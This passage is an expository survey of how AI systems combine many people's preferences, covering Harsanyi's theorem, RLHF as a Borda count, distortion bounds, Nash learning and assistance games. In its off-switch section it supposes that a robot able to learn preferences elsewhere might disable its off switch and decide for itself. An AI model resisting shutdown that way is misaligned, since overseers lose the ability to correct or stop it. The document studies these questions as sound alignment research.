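Greaves replies that the objection assumes a precise measure of welfare that nobody had. Early utilitarians could say that one life went better than another, but their use of "welfare" may have been too vague to settle whether one gain was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make the word exact, not confusing utility with another quantity. Greaves thinks the remaining dispute is about the meaning of words.

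Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a reply that doesn't depend on what early utilitarians meant. They assume an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, however measured, and who can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, given a wide enough variety of outcomes, the welfare numbers must then also be utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The square-root example shows why. Adding welfare ranks X above Z, while adding square roots ranks Z above X, so one observer can't use both. Different weights could make the two sums agree about X and Z, but no weights could make them agree across a wide range of outcomes.

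The reply depends on the assumption about lotteries. Suppose Alice can have a welfare of 4 for certain or a coin toss between 9 and 0. If her utility is the square root of her welfare, she prefers the certain 4, because it has a utility of 2 and the toss has an expected utility of 1.5. An observer who maximises expected welfare prefers the toss, because it has an expected welfare of 4.5. If the choice affects nobody else, the observer breaks the Pareto principle by choosing the toss. So a utilitarian can resist Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument by insisting that Alice is too cautious about her own welfare, but then has to overrule her on a gamble that affects only her.

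This dispute is more than verbal for a designer, because utilities that a machine learns from people's gambles reflect their caution as well as their welfare. On a 0-to-1 scale, an outcome that gives half the maximum welfare has a utility of 0.5 for someone who is neutral about risk, but 0.71 for a more cautious person whose utility is the square root of their welfare. The machine would therefore favour compromises more strongly when it served cautious people.

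### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to events. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that it will rain on Saturday, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. They bet 10 units of welfare each, and arranging the bet costs each of them 1. Alice expects to gain

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5

and Bob expects to gain 5 as well. But if it rains, Alice gains 9 and Bob loses 11, and if it stays dry, the reverse happens. Their total welfare falls by 2 in either case.

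Alice and Bob both want the bet, so by the Pareto principle a machine acting for both should place it. But if the machine maximises the plain sum of their welfare, it should refuse, whatever probability it assigns to rain. Alice and Bob agree for reasons that can't both be right. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* recounts that the economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

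Changing the weights isn't an attractive solution. A machine that gave Bob no weight and adopted Alice's beliefs would accept the bet. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes earlier proofs that the Pareto principle leads to this kind of dictatorship when beliefs differ and the group has to maximise expected utility with probabilities of its own. The paper also proves that it is still hard to respect unanimity without ignoring somebody when beliefs are handled more flexibly.

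A machine could instead follow unanimous preferences only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. In 2004 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proved that, under a restriction of this kind, the group's probabilities must be a weighted average of its members'. With equal weights, the machine would put the chance of rain at 50% and turn down the bet. But averaging people's beliefs and then updating on new evidence can give a different answer from updating first and then averaging.

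*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses an example of two politicians to show that agreement can be spurious even when people hold the same beliefs. The same problem arises with the bet if Alice and Bob both think that the chance of rain could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither can conclude that refusing the bet is at least as good for them as taking it, because each would expect to gain at some probability in that range. If the machine had to respect this shared doubt, it couldn't conclude that refusing is at least as good overall, even though it knows that the bet will reduce the total by 2. The paper therefore requires the machine to respect such agreement only when people have the same tastes. This requirement wouldn't apply to Alice and Bob, because they want opposite weather.

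### Rewarding accurate predictions

Some researchers keep the Pareto principle and allow the weights to change. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a robot that acts for two principals, its owners Alice and Bob, and will divide a cake between them. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

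If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy. No fixed weights can produce it, because a robot with fixed weights would ignore the colour. It would give Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the weight was below one third, split the cake if her share was between one third and two thirds, and give her the whole cake if it was higher.

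Desai and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to use each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal, and to weight each principal's expected utility by

starting weight × probability that principal gave to what the robot has observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, so she gets all of it. If two principals always give the same probabilities to what the robot observes, their relative weights never change, and the objective reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

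The proof combines the two principals' problems into one. In the combined problem, a hidden coin flip, biased according to the starting weights, has placed the robot either in the world as Alice believes it to be, where only her utility counts, or in the world as Bob believes it to be, where only his does. The robot's expected utility is then the weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob each expect. As observations arrive, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that it is in each world. If the observations fit Alice's beliefs better than Bob's, the robot therefore gives more weight to her utility.

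Small differences in accuracy compound. If Alice gave a 60% probability to each of ten independent events that happened, and Bob gave each 40%, her weight relative to his grows about 58-fold. Someone who was certain of a falsehood loses all their weight as soon as an observation contradicts it. In an experiment by Desai and colleagues, a simulated robot crossed a frozen lake towards one of two goals. The first principal was sure that the robot's moves would always succeed, while the second believed that 20% would fail. In a world where moves always succeeded, the robot initially headed for the second principal's goal, then turned towards the first's after eight successful moves. In a world where moves could fail, the robot's first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell to zero for the rest of the run.

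This can seem unfair, because how well people predict a cake's colour has nothing to do with how hungry they are. People with more education or better data will also tend to predict better, and a long-running machine could turn that advantage into lasting control. Both principals agreed to the policy, but the loser agreed because of a mistake. The cake policy also has the same defect as the bet on rain. The total utility is 30 whatever the cake's colour, but splitting the cake would have produced 40.

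Critch doesn't recommend the rule. He told Filan (2020) in an interview, "I don't think that's how you should do things". He sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. If two countries might otherwise race to build rival AI systems, a policy that looks better to both could persuade them to share a single system. But the losing country may want to leave once the system stops serving it. In the frozen-lake experiment, the second principal's expected reward dropped sharply when the robot turned away.

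Critch would like principals to share information, which would remove some disagreements before they turned into bets. This requires them to be honest about what they believe and want. *New paper* (2017), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post about an earlier version of the result, lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, along with how principals could trade information for control and how to account for their different fallback options.

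### When people value the future differently

Principals who agree about the facts may still discount the future at different rates. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel that earns Alice and Bob $3 million each per year. They can expand it at any time, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their earnings to $6 million each per year from the next year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted value of each plan in millions of dollars.

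| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand immediately and Bob never wants to, but the sum of their utilities is highest if they wait two years. Each year of waiting cuts Alice's gain from expansion by a third and Bob's loss by two thirds, so at first delay helps Bob more than it hurts Alice.

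A machine can carry out this plan only if it keeps track of time. If it considered only the current state of the hotel, it would face the same situation every year and make the same choice, so it would expand at once or never, for a total of at most 13.5. Expanding with a probability of one quarter each year would raise the expected total to 13.67, still less than the best plan. A machine that recalculated its plan each year would do no better, because it would always decide to wait two more years.

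Bahmani and colleagues prove that a machine can always maximise the sum without randomising and with no memory beyond a count of the steps so far. If no two discount factors are extremely close together, their algorithm finds such a plan in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows manageably with the size of the problem. But deciding whether a plan with no memory at all can reach a given total is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

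The algorithm works because the most patient principal's preferences eventually outweigh everyone else's. After j years, a dollar for Alice counts 2ʲ times as much as a dollar for Bob, or over a thousand times as much after ten years. The machine can therefore work out what is best for Alice in the long run, using Bob's preferences only to break ties, and then check whether to act differently in the early years. In tests with two principals, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000.

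Computing the best plan is thus easier than justifying the decision to add Alice's and Bob's values. A steady $3 million a year is worth 9 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob only because she discounts the future less, so adding their values favours the more patient person. If we rescale the values so that the same steady income counts equally for both, the best plan is to wait three years instead of two. The discount factors don't determine which scale to use.

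Differences in patience can also produce agreements that one person later regrets. Suppose Alice and Bob never expand the hotel and have $6 million a year to divide. An equal split is worth 9 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob. They both prefer a plan in which Bob takes everything in the first year and Alice takes everything afterwards, which is worth 12 to her and 6 to him. If Bob discounts the future because he plans to leave the business, the plan serves him well. But if he just hasn't thought about next year, his consent is no better evidence that the plan is good for him than his acceptance of a bet based on a false belief.

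## Learning a common objective from human feedback

A machine can add or multiply people's utilities only if it is given them, and developers of language models don't have them. They have comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many people's choices into one score for each answer. When people disagree, the method of calculating the scores determines whose preferences prevail, so it works as a voting rule whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

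### How comparisons become a score

Developers ask for comparisons because, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, people are far better at recognising a good answer than at spelling out what makes it good. First, annotators choose between pairs of answers. Developers then train a reward model, a program that gives each answer y a score r(y), so that the gaps between scores predict the choices:

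probability that y beats z = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts an even split if the scores are equal, 73% choosing y if y's score is higher by 1, and 95% choosing y if it is higher by 3. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Finally, developers tune the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. If the tuning worked perfectly, the chance of each answer would become proportional to

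starting chance × e^(λ × r(y))

where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

The formula gives each answer a single score. That makes sense if annotators all want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, because the mistakes average out. If they want different things, the formula still treats their disagreement as noise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

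### The learned score is a Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks answers by the probability that a random person prefers each one to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model's learned scores rank answers in exactly the same order if annotators supply unlimited comparisons and the model can give each answer any score.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual win rate, because if the model predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

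Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Both groups compare every pair equally often and always choose the answer they prefer.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Learned score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

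B gets the highest score, although majorities prefer A to B and A to C. The learned scores predict that 42% of people would choose A over B, but 60% actually would. If the starting model gave the three answers equally often, tuning with λ = 1 would make it give B 51% of the time and A 38%. With λ = 10, it would give B 95% of the time.

Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. Under the Borda count, a third option can reverse the order of two others, which violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

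Many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores, which can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model, still follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

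Whether B is a bad choice depends on how strongly people prefer some answers to others. The Borda count favours widely acceptable answers, and B is nobody's last choice. But suppose the first group's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.1 and 0, and the second group's are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, measured on a common scale. Average welfare is then 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B. A does better because the first group finds B nearly as bad as C, while the second group would be quite happy with A.

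### What comparisons leave out

The same rankings also fit utilities that favour B. If the first group's utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0 and the second group's are 0, 1 and 0.9, average welfare is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. Annotators who always pick the answer they prefer would produce identical data in both cases, so no method could use that data to choose the better answer every time.

Real annotators are less consistent, and that helps a little. Someone who barely prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other, so the frequency of their choices carries some information about strength. Gölz and colleagues model this by giving each person their own Bradley–Terry formula:

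probability that a person picks y over z = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(y) − u(z)))

Here u is that person's utility, between 0 and 1, and β measures how closely choices follow utility. If one person answered the same questions many times, a developer could work out the gaps between that person's utilities. But annotators often answer each question only once, and pooling their answers loses this information again, because the probability of choosing the better answer levels off as the utility gap grows. With β = 10, a gap of 0.1 makes someone choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 1, ten times as large, raises that only to just under 100%.

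Suppose a question has a hundred possible answers. About 32% of annotators give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 68% give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. With β = 10, the annotators split evenly on every pair of answers. The special answer has an average utility of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for each of the others, but no one could identify it from the pooled data.

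The model also assumes how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's. It uses the same β for everyone, so if Ann and Bob each choose one answer over another 73% of the time, the model treats their preferences as equally strong. If Bob is just more careless than Ann, the model underestimates how much he cares.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher, as any sensible voting rule would. But a real reward model can't set each answer's score independently. It calculates scores from features of the answers. This lets it score answers nobody has compared, but it also means that a change that improves one score alters others.

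Suppose answers can include jokes, diagrams and footnotes, and annotators form three equal groups. Each group has a different favourite extra, which is worth 3 to its members, and they lose 1 for each of the other two. Everyone prefers an answer with all three extras to a plain one, because 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. But when annotators compare a plain answer with one that has a single extra, two thirds of them choose the plain one. A reward model that is trained on these comparisons and adds up a number for each extra will give each one −0.69. It will therefore score the answer with all three about 2.1 below the plain answer, even though everyone prefers it. Adding comparisons between these two answers to the data doesn't correct the ranking if they make up less than a tenth of the total.

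*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such reversals can happen even when every annotator has ranked all the answers in the data. The theorem covers models that add up weighted features and a wide class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry. These methods fit all the comparisons at once, so they may reverse a unanimous preference to fit the rest better. The paper also proves that any rule for such models that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. It does construct a more complicated rule that always preserves unanimous preferences, and also follows the majority's ranking whenever a model of this kind can represent it.

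One reply is that modern reward models learn their features as well as the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy have shown the same failure in richer models. They also concede that perfect unanimity is rare in practice. The theorems show that reversals are possible, but only tests on deployed reward models would show how common they are.

### Counting paraphrases as candidates

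Language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings, and the Borda count treats each wording as a separate candidate. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the data also include three paraphrases of A, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of it. Each version of A now has a Borda score of 54%, and B's score falls to 52% because B is compared with four versions of A. A now wins, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

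Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, which gives each answer less weight the more similar answers there are. If A, B and C cover equal shares of the range of possible answers, the four versions of A together count as one answer, and B wins again. The scores become stable but still don't measure welfare, since B was the worse answer under the first set of utilities. Somebody also has to decide how to measure similarity, and most measures of wording would rate two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" as similar, even though they can give opposite advice.

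### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's distortion, which is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

average utility of the best policy / average utility of the learned policy

A distortion of 5 means people may get as little as a fifth of the welfare they could have had. The bounds below assume unlimited data and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model described above.

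If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. The hundred-answer example shows why. A method that can't tell which answer is special will nearly always give one of the others, and the ratio of 0.32 to 0.07 is already close to the limit of 5 for β = 10.

When the tuned model's answers are unrestricted, RLHF's distortion is at most D². For large β, this distortion is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable minimum.

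| β | Unavoidable distortion, D | Upper bound for RLHF, D² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

RLHF can do far worse when the penalty keeps the tuned model close to the starting one. Suppose β = 10 and there are three answers, F, G and H. One person in a thousand gives G a utility of 1 and the others 0, while everyone else gives H 1, F 0.1 and G 0. H appears in comparisons two thousand times as often as F or G, so the scores of F and G depend almost entirely on how they do against H. Both nearly always lose, but G gets the higher score because its few supporters prefer it strongly enough that it wins slightly more often. If the starting model almost never gives H and the penalty prevents that from changing, RLHF can only shift the model between F and G. It shifts the model toward G, which has an average utility of 0.001, and away from F, which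 has 0.1. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats, without giving answers a score. People prefer this policy's answers to any other policy's answers to the same prompts at least half the time on average. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each of two policies is rewarded when annotators prefer its answer. In practice, developers approach it by self-play, training a model against answers from its own earlier versions.

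If one answer wins a majority against every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the first example it gives A. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy randomizes among answers. Suppose 80% prefer x to y, 60% prefer y to z and 60% prefer z to x. The policy then gives x 20% of the time, y 20% and z 60%, and no answer or mixture of answers beats it. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. Giving each answer a single score can't represent such a cycle, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls a critical limitation of RLHF.

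Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D, the lowest any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This holds however the developers choose the pairs and however close the tuned model has to stay to the starting one. The proof replaces the curved choice formula with a straight-line bound. For any two answers y and z,

probability that y beats z − ½ ≤ β × (L × average utility of y − ℓ × average utility of z)

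where L = ¼ and ℓ = L/D. Now let y come from the Nash policy and z from the policy with the highest average utility. The left side can't be negative, because the Nash policy never loses on average, so its average utility must be at least ℓ/L = 1/D of the best. The proof for RLHF has to use the same bound twice, which is where D² comes from.

Nash learning has a better worst case, but it can still do worse in particular cases. With the second set of utilities for A, B and C, it still selects A, which gives an average welfare of 0.6 instead of 0.94. A 51% majority also wins every time under Nash learning, however much the other 49% would lose.

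The guarantee covers only the average over everybody, so particular groups can do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to every group on a predefined list, even if the groups overlap, by letting the model give different people different answers. If half of users have utilities of 1 and 0 for two answers and the other half have 0 and 1, a policy that treats everybody alike averages 0.5, while one that gives each user the answer they prefer averages 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, their method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Personalization works for coffee because each person can have a different cup, but it can't help when one decision binds everyone, such as which patient gets a kidney.

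### The case for RLHF as a decent aligner

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied to the exponential result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply keeps the assumption that each person follows a Bradley–Terry formula and adds reward clipping, which limits how extreme the learned scores can be. It traces the exponential losses to a mismatch, like the one involving H, between the answers annotators compare and those the starting model gives.

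The reply measures this mismatch with B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model. RLHF's distortion grows in proportion to β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, over a range of penalty strengths that the reply calls representative. Because B is a logarithm, a thousandfold mismatch adds only about 7 to it. If the two frequencies match, the distortion is proportional to β, the best possible growth rate.

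This is a good defence of RLHF when annotators compare fresh answers from the model that developers are about to tune, but a weaker one when developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further than the theorem and describes a tuned model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one when there is no mismatch. The theorem compares RLHF only with other methods that learn from the same limited data, and at β = 10 even the best of those can't guarantee more than a fifth of the attainable welfare.

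### Asking each person two questions

Suppose half the annotators in one population like both jokes and diagrams, and the other half dislike both. In a second population, half like jokes but dislike diagrams, and the other half have the opposite tastes. If each person is asked about only jokes or only diagrams, the populations look the same, because both split evenly on each question. Asking each person both questions distinguishes them, because the two answers always agree in the first population and always differ in the second. A response with both jokes and diagrams delights half of the first population and annoys the rest, but leaves everyone in the second roughly indifferent. Average utility is the same in both cases, but a designer who cares about inequality would want to know which population it is.

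*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. One comparison is enough if annotators respond only when they strongly prefer one of the answers. A developer could then maximise the product of utilities, or the average minus a penalty for inequality, as easily as the sum. Part of the extra work is only record-keeping, because preference datasets usually don't record which annotator gave which answer.

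The paper also proves that one ordinary comparison per person is enough to maximise average welfare. This seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that developers can find a pair of answers to test any combination of features, and that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, as in the heart-transplant survey. The method can therefore estimate what each person cares about, but not whether one person cares more than another.

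Asking each person more questions helps only if the method uses the links between that person's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and Nash learning can't guarantee a distortion below D, however many comparisons each person makes, because both methods pool everyone's answers. Halpern and colleagues mention other ways to gather information, such as asking people to pick the best of three options or recording how long they take to decide.

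### Working with impact on each person

If developers know each person's preferences, they can choose how to combine them instead of leaving that to the fitting procedure. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimate a separate list of feature weights for each person from that person's own choices. They then summarise everything an algorithm does in one list of numbers, its impact:

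impact = average over decisions of (features of option 1 − features of option 2) × (chance of choosing option 1 − ½)

A person's welfare is the sum of the impacts on each feature, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. A welfare of zero means that the algorithm serves them no better than a coin toss.

Suppose an algorithm allocates kidneys and faces two kinds of decision equally often. In the first, patient 1 would gain 10 more years of life than patient 2 but has waited 4 years less. In the second, patient 1 would gain 2 more years but has waited 6 years less. If the algorithm picks patient 1 in the first case and patient 2 in the second, its impact is 2 on life-years and 0.5 on waiting time. Ann gives both features a weight of 1, so her welfare is 2.5. Bob weights life-years at 0.2 and waiting time at 1, so his welfare is 0.9. The first decision alone gives Bob −1, but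 the second outweighs that loss.

Welfare is a simple sum in these terms, so a designer can maximise the total subject to conditions, such as a minimum level of welfare for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution still maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. They also consider a model trained by RLHF that chooses each option as often as its scores predict people would. They prove that, if this model faces the same mix of decisions as in training, it has the same expected impact as one that picks a random annotator for each decision and does what that annotator would do. Tuning the model more strongly towards the highest-scoring option would break the equivalence.

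If a random person's preferences are followed, nobody can gain by lying about their own. But this method ignores how strongly people feel, so in the worst case it can lose nearly all the attainable welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on real choices in four domains. The table shows this loss and the share of people's held-out choices that the estimated weights predicted correctly.

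| Domain | Number of features | Choices predicted | Welfare lost by following a random person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 15 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Charitable food distribution | 7 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss was smallest for kidneys, where respondents mostly agreed on which features were good and differed over how much they mattered. For language-model answers, with 2,387 annotators, some people did worse than they would have with a coin toss under RLHF, under the random-person rule and even under the policy with the highest total welfare. A floor on each person's welfare removed these harms but lowered the average. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

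The trolley results are the least reliable, because weights that predict only 60% of choices are not much better than guessing. Allowing for more complicated preferences clearly improved prediction only for kidneys, where this barely changed the welfare results. A larger concern is the common scale, because the fitted weights are larger for people who choose more consistently. A decisive annotator therefore counts for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much. As in the heart-transplant survey, the kidney figures measure agreement with the respondents' opinions, not the patients' welfare.

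## Objectives that do not need a known welfare function

RLHF fixes a score before deployment and tunes the model as if that score were correct. In an assistance game, a machine starts out uncertain about what a person wants and keeps learning from the person's behaviour while it works.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game for one human and one robot. The human's reward function is drawn from a known probability distribution, and only the human sees the result. At each step, they both observe the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, given by the human's function. The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's total reward. If it notices that she heads for the coffee machine every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

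*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced this to a single decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose Ana's vacuum cleaner is ready to start. It assigns a 70% probability to Ana wanting the floor cleaned now, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 30% probability to the baby being asleep, in which case the noise would be worth −15 to her.

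| What the vacuum does | Ana wants it on (70%) | Baby asleep (30%) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts at once | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks first | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Asking is worth 4.5 more than starting because Ana's answer depends on what the vacuum doesn't know. If she answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 1.25, and the vacuum should start without asking.

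Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always makes the choice that is better for her, asking is never worse than the alternatives. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm. The proof assumes that asking does not itself reduce her utility. In the example, if the interruption reduced Ana's utility by more than 4.5, it would be better to start without asking.

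People also make mistakes. If Ana gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 11.5e, which is still the best option as long as e is below 39%. But if the vacuum is 95% sure that she wants the floor cleaned, asking is best only if she errs less than about 7% of the time. When the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

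Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is certain of the action's value has a reason to ask only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a robot that learns from the preferences a person reports. If that person is fallible, the robot must be uncertain to have any reason to leave its off switch working.

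Uncertainty isn't enough, however, if the human's judgement is poor. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible either, because it then has no basis for choosing which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot that could learn about her preferences another way might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself.

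### Teaching the machine

Since the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a human makes two items of stationery while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 from her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Designers should therefore expect people to behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them.

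A robot that doesn't expect the human to teach it can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape the human wants, the next block has to go on the side. For the other shape, it can go on the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives the shape the human wants a probability of only 25%, and assumes the human places blocks like someone building alone, who would use the side every time for that shape and half the time for the other. Seeing a block on the side then raises the probability to just 40%, so the robot finishes the other shape. It would do the same if the human put the block on top. A robot that expects the human to teach it reasons that anyone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, so a block on the side must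 mean the human wants the shape that requires it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method finds the best strategies exactly when people can identify their goal with a single action like this. Most assistance games are much harder to solve. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, 2026) studied a many-round version in which the person's preferences can change between rounds. Their efficient algorithms earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible over many rounds. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

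They assume that the assistant sees the reward after every round, but designers lack that number when the reward is someone's welfare. They also assume that preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, which excludes the case of a machine that gradually changes what people want.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained a neural network to predict a person's actions and rewards, then used the predictions to plan instead of computing an exact solution. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In simulation, a program that imitates human players completed 70.8% of the house alone, using 200 building actions. With the assistant, the program completed 79.8% using 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help, and rated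 it nearly as helpful as a human expert. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than in earlier experiments, which had fewer than 20 possible goals. But every correct block was worth one point, and the assistant only had to find out which house the player wanted. For an assistant that serves someone's wider interests, the scoring rule would be unknown too.

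An assistance game removes the need to write down a person's preferences in advance, but the designer still has to supply a list of possible reward functions and a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. If every function on the list ignores noise, the vacuum will treat cleaning as certain to help Ana and will have no reason to ask her. The game also doesn't resolve the question of welfare, since a robot that defers to Ana about the noise does nothing for her asthma.

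### Several people, one machine

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the assistance game to a robot that acts for several people. The robot maximises a social welfare function, such as the sum of their rewards or the smallest of them, but each person wants the best result for themselves. A person gains nothing by misleading a robot that helps only them, but if it helps two people with different tastes, both may gain by misleading it.

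Suppose a heating system watches how Ann and Bob set the thermostat, and afterwards keeps the house at the average. Ann likes 18°C and Bob likes 22°C, so if both are honest, they get 20. Bob can get his 22 by choosing 26 while the system is learning. Ann's best reply is then to choose 10, which brings the average back to 18, and the contest continues until one of them reaches the end of the dial. Many programs that learn from demonstrations similarly match the average of what they see. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a person can quickly compute the most effective exaggeration against such a program. It compares this with Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users and posted racist comments within a day because pranksters fed it extreme messages.

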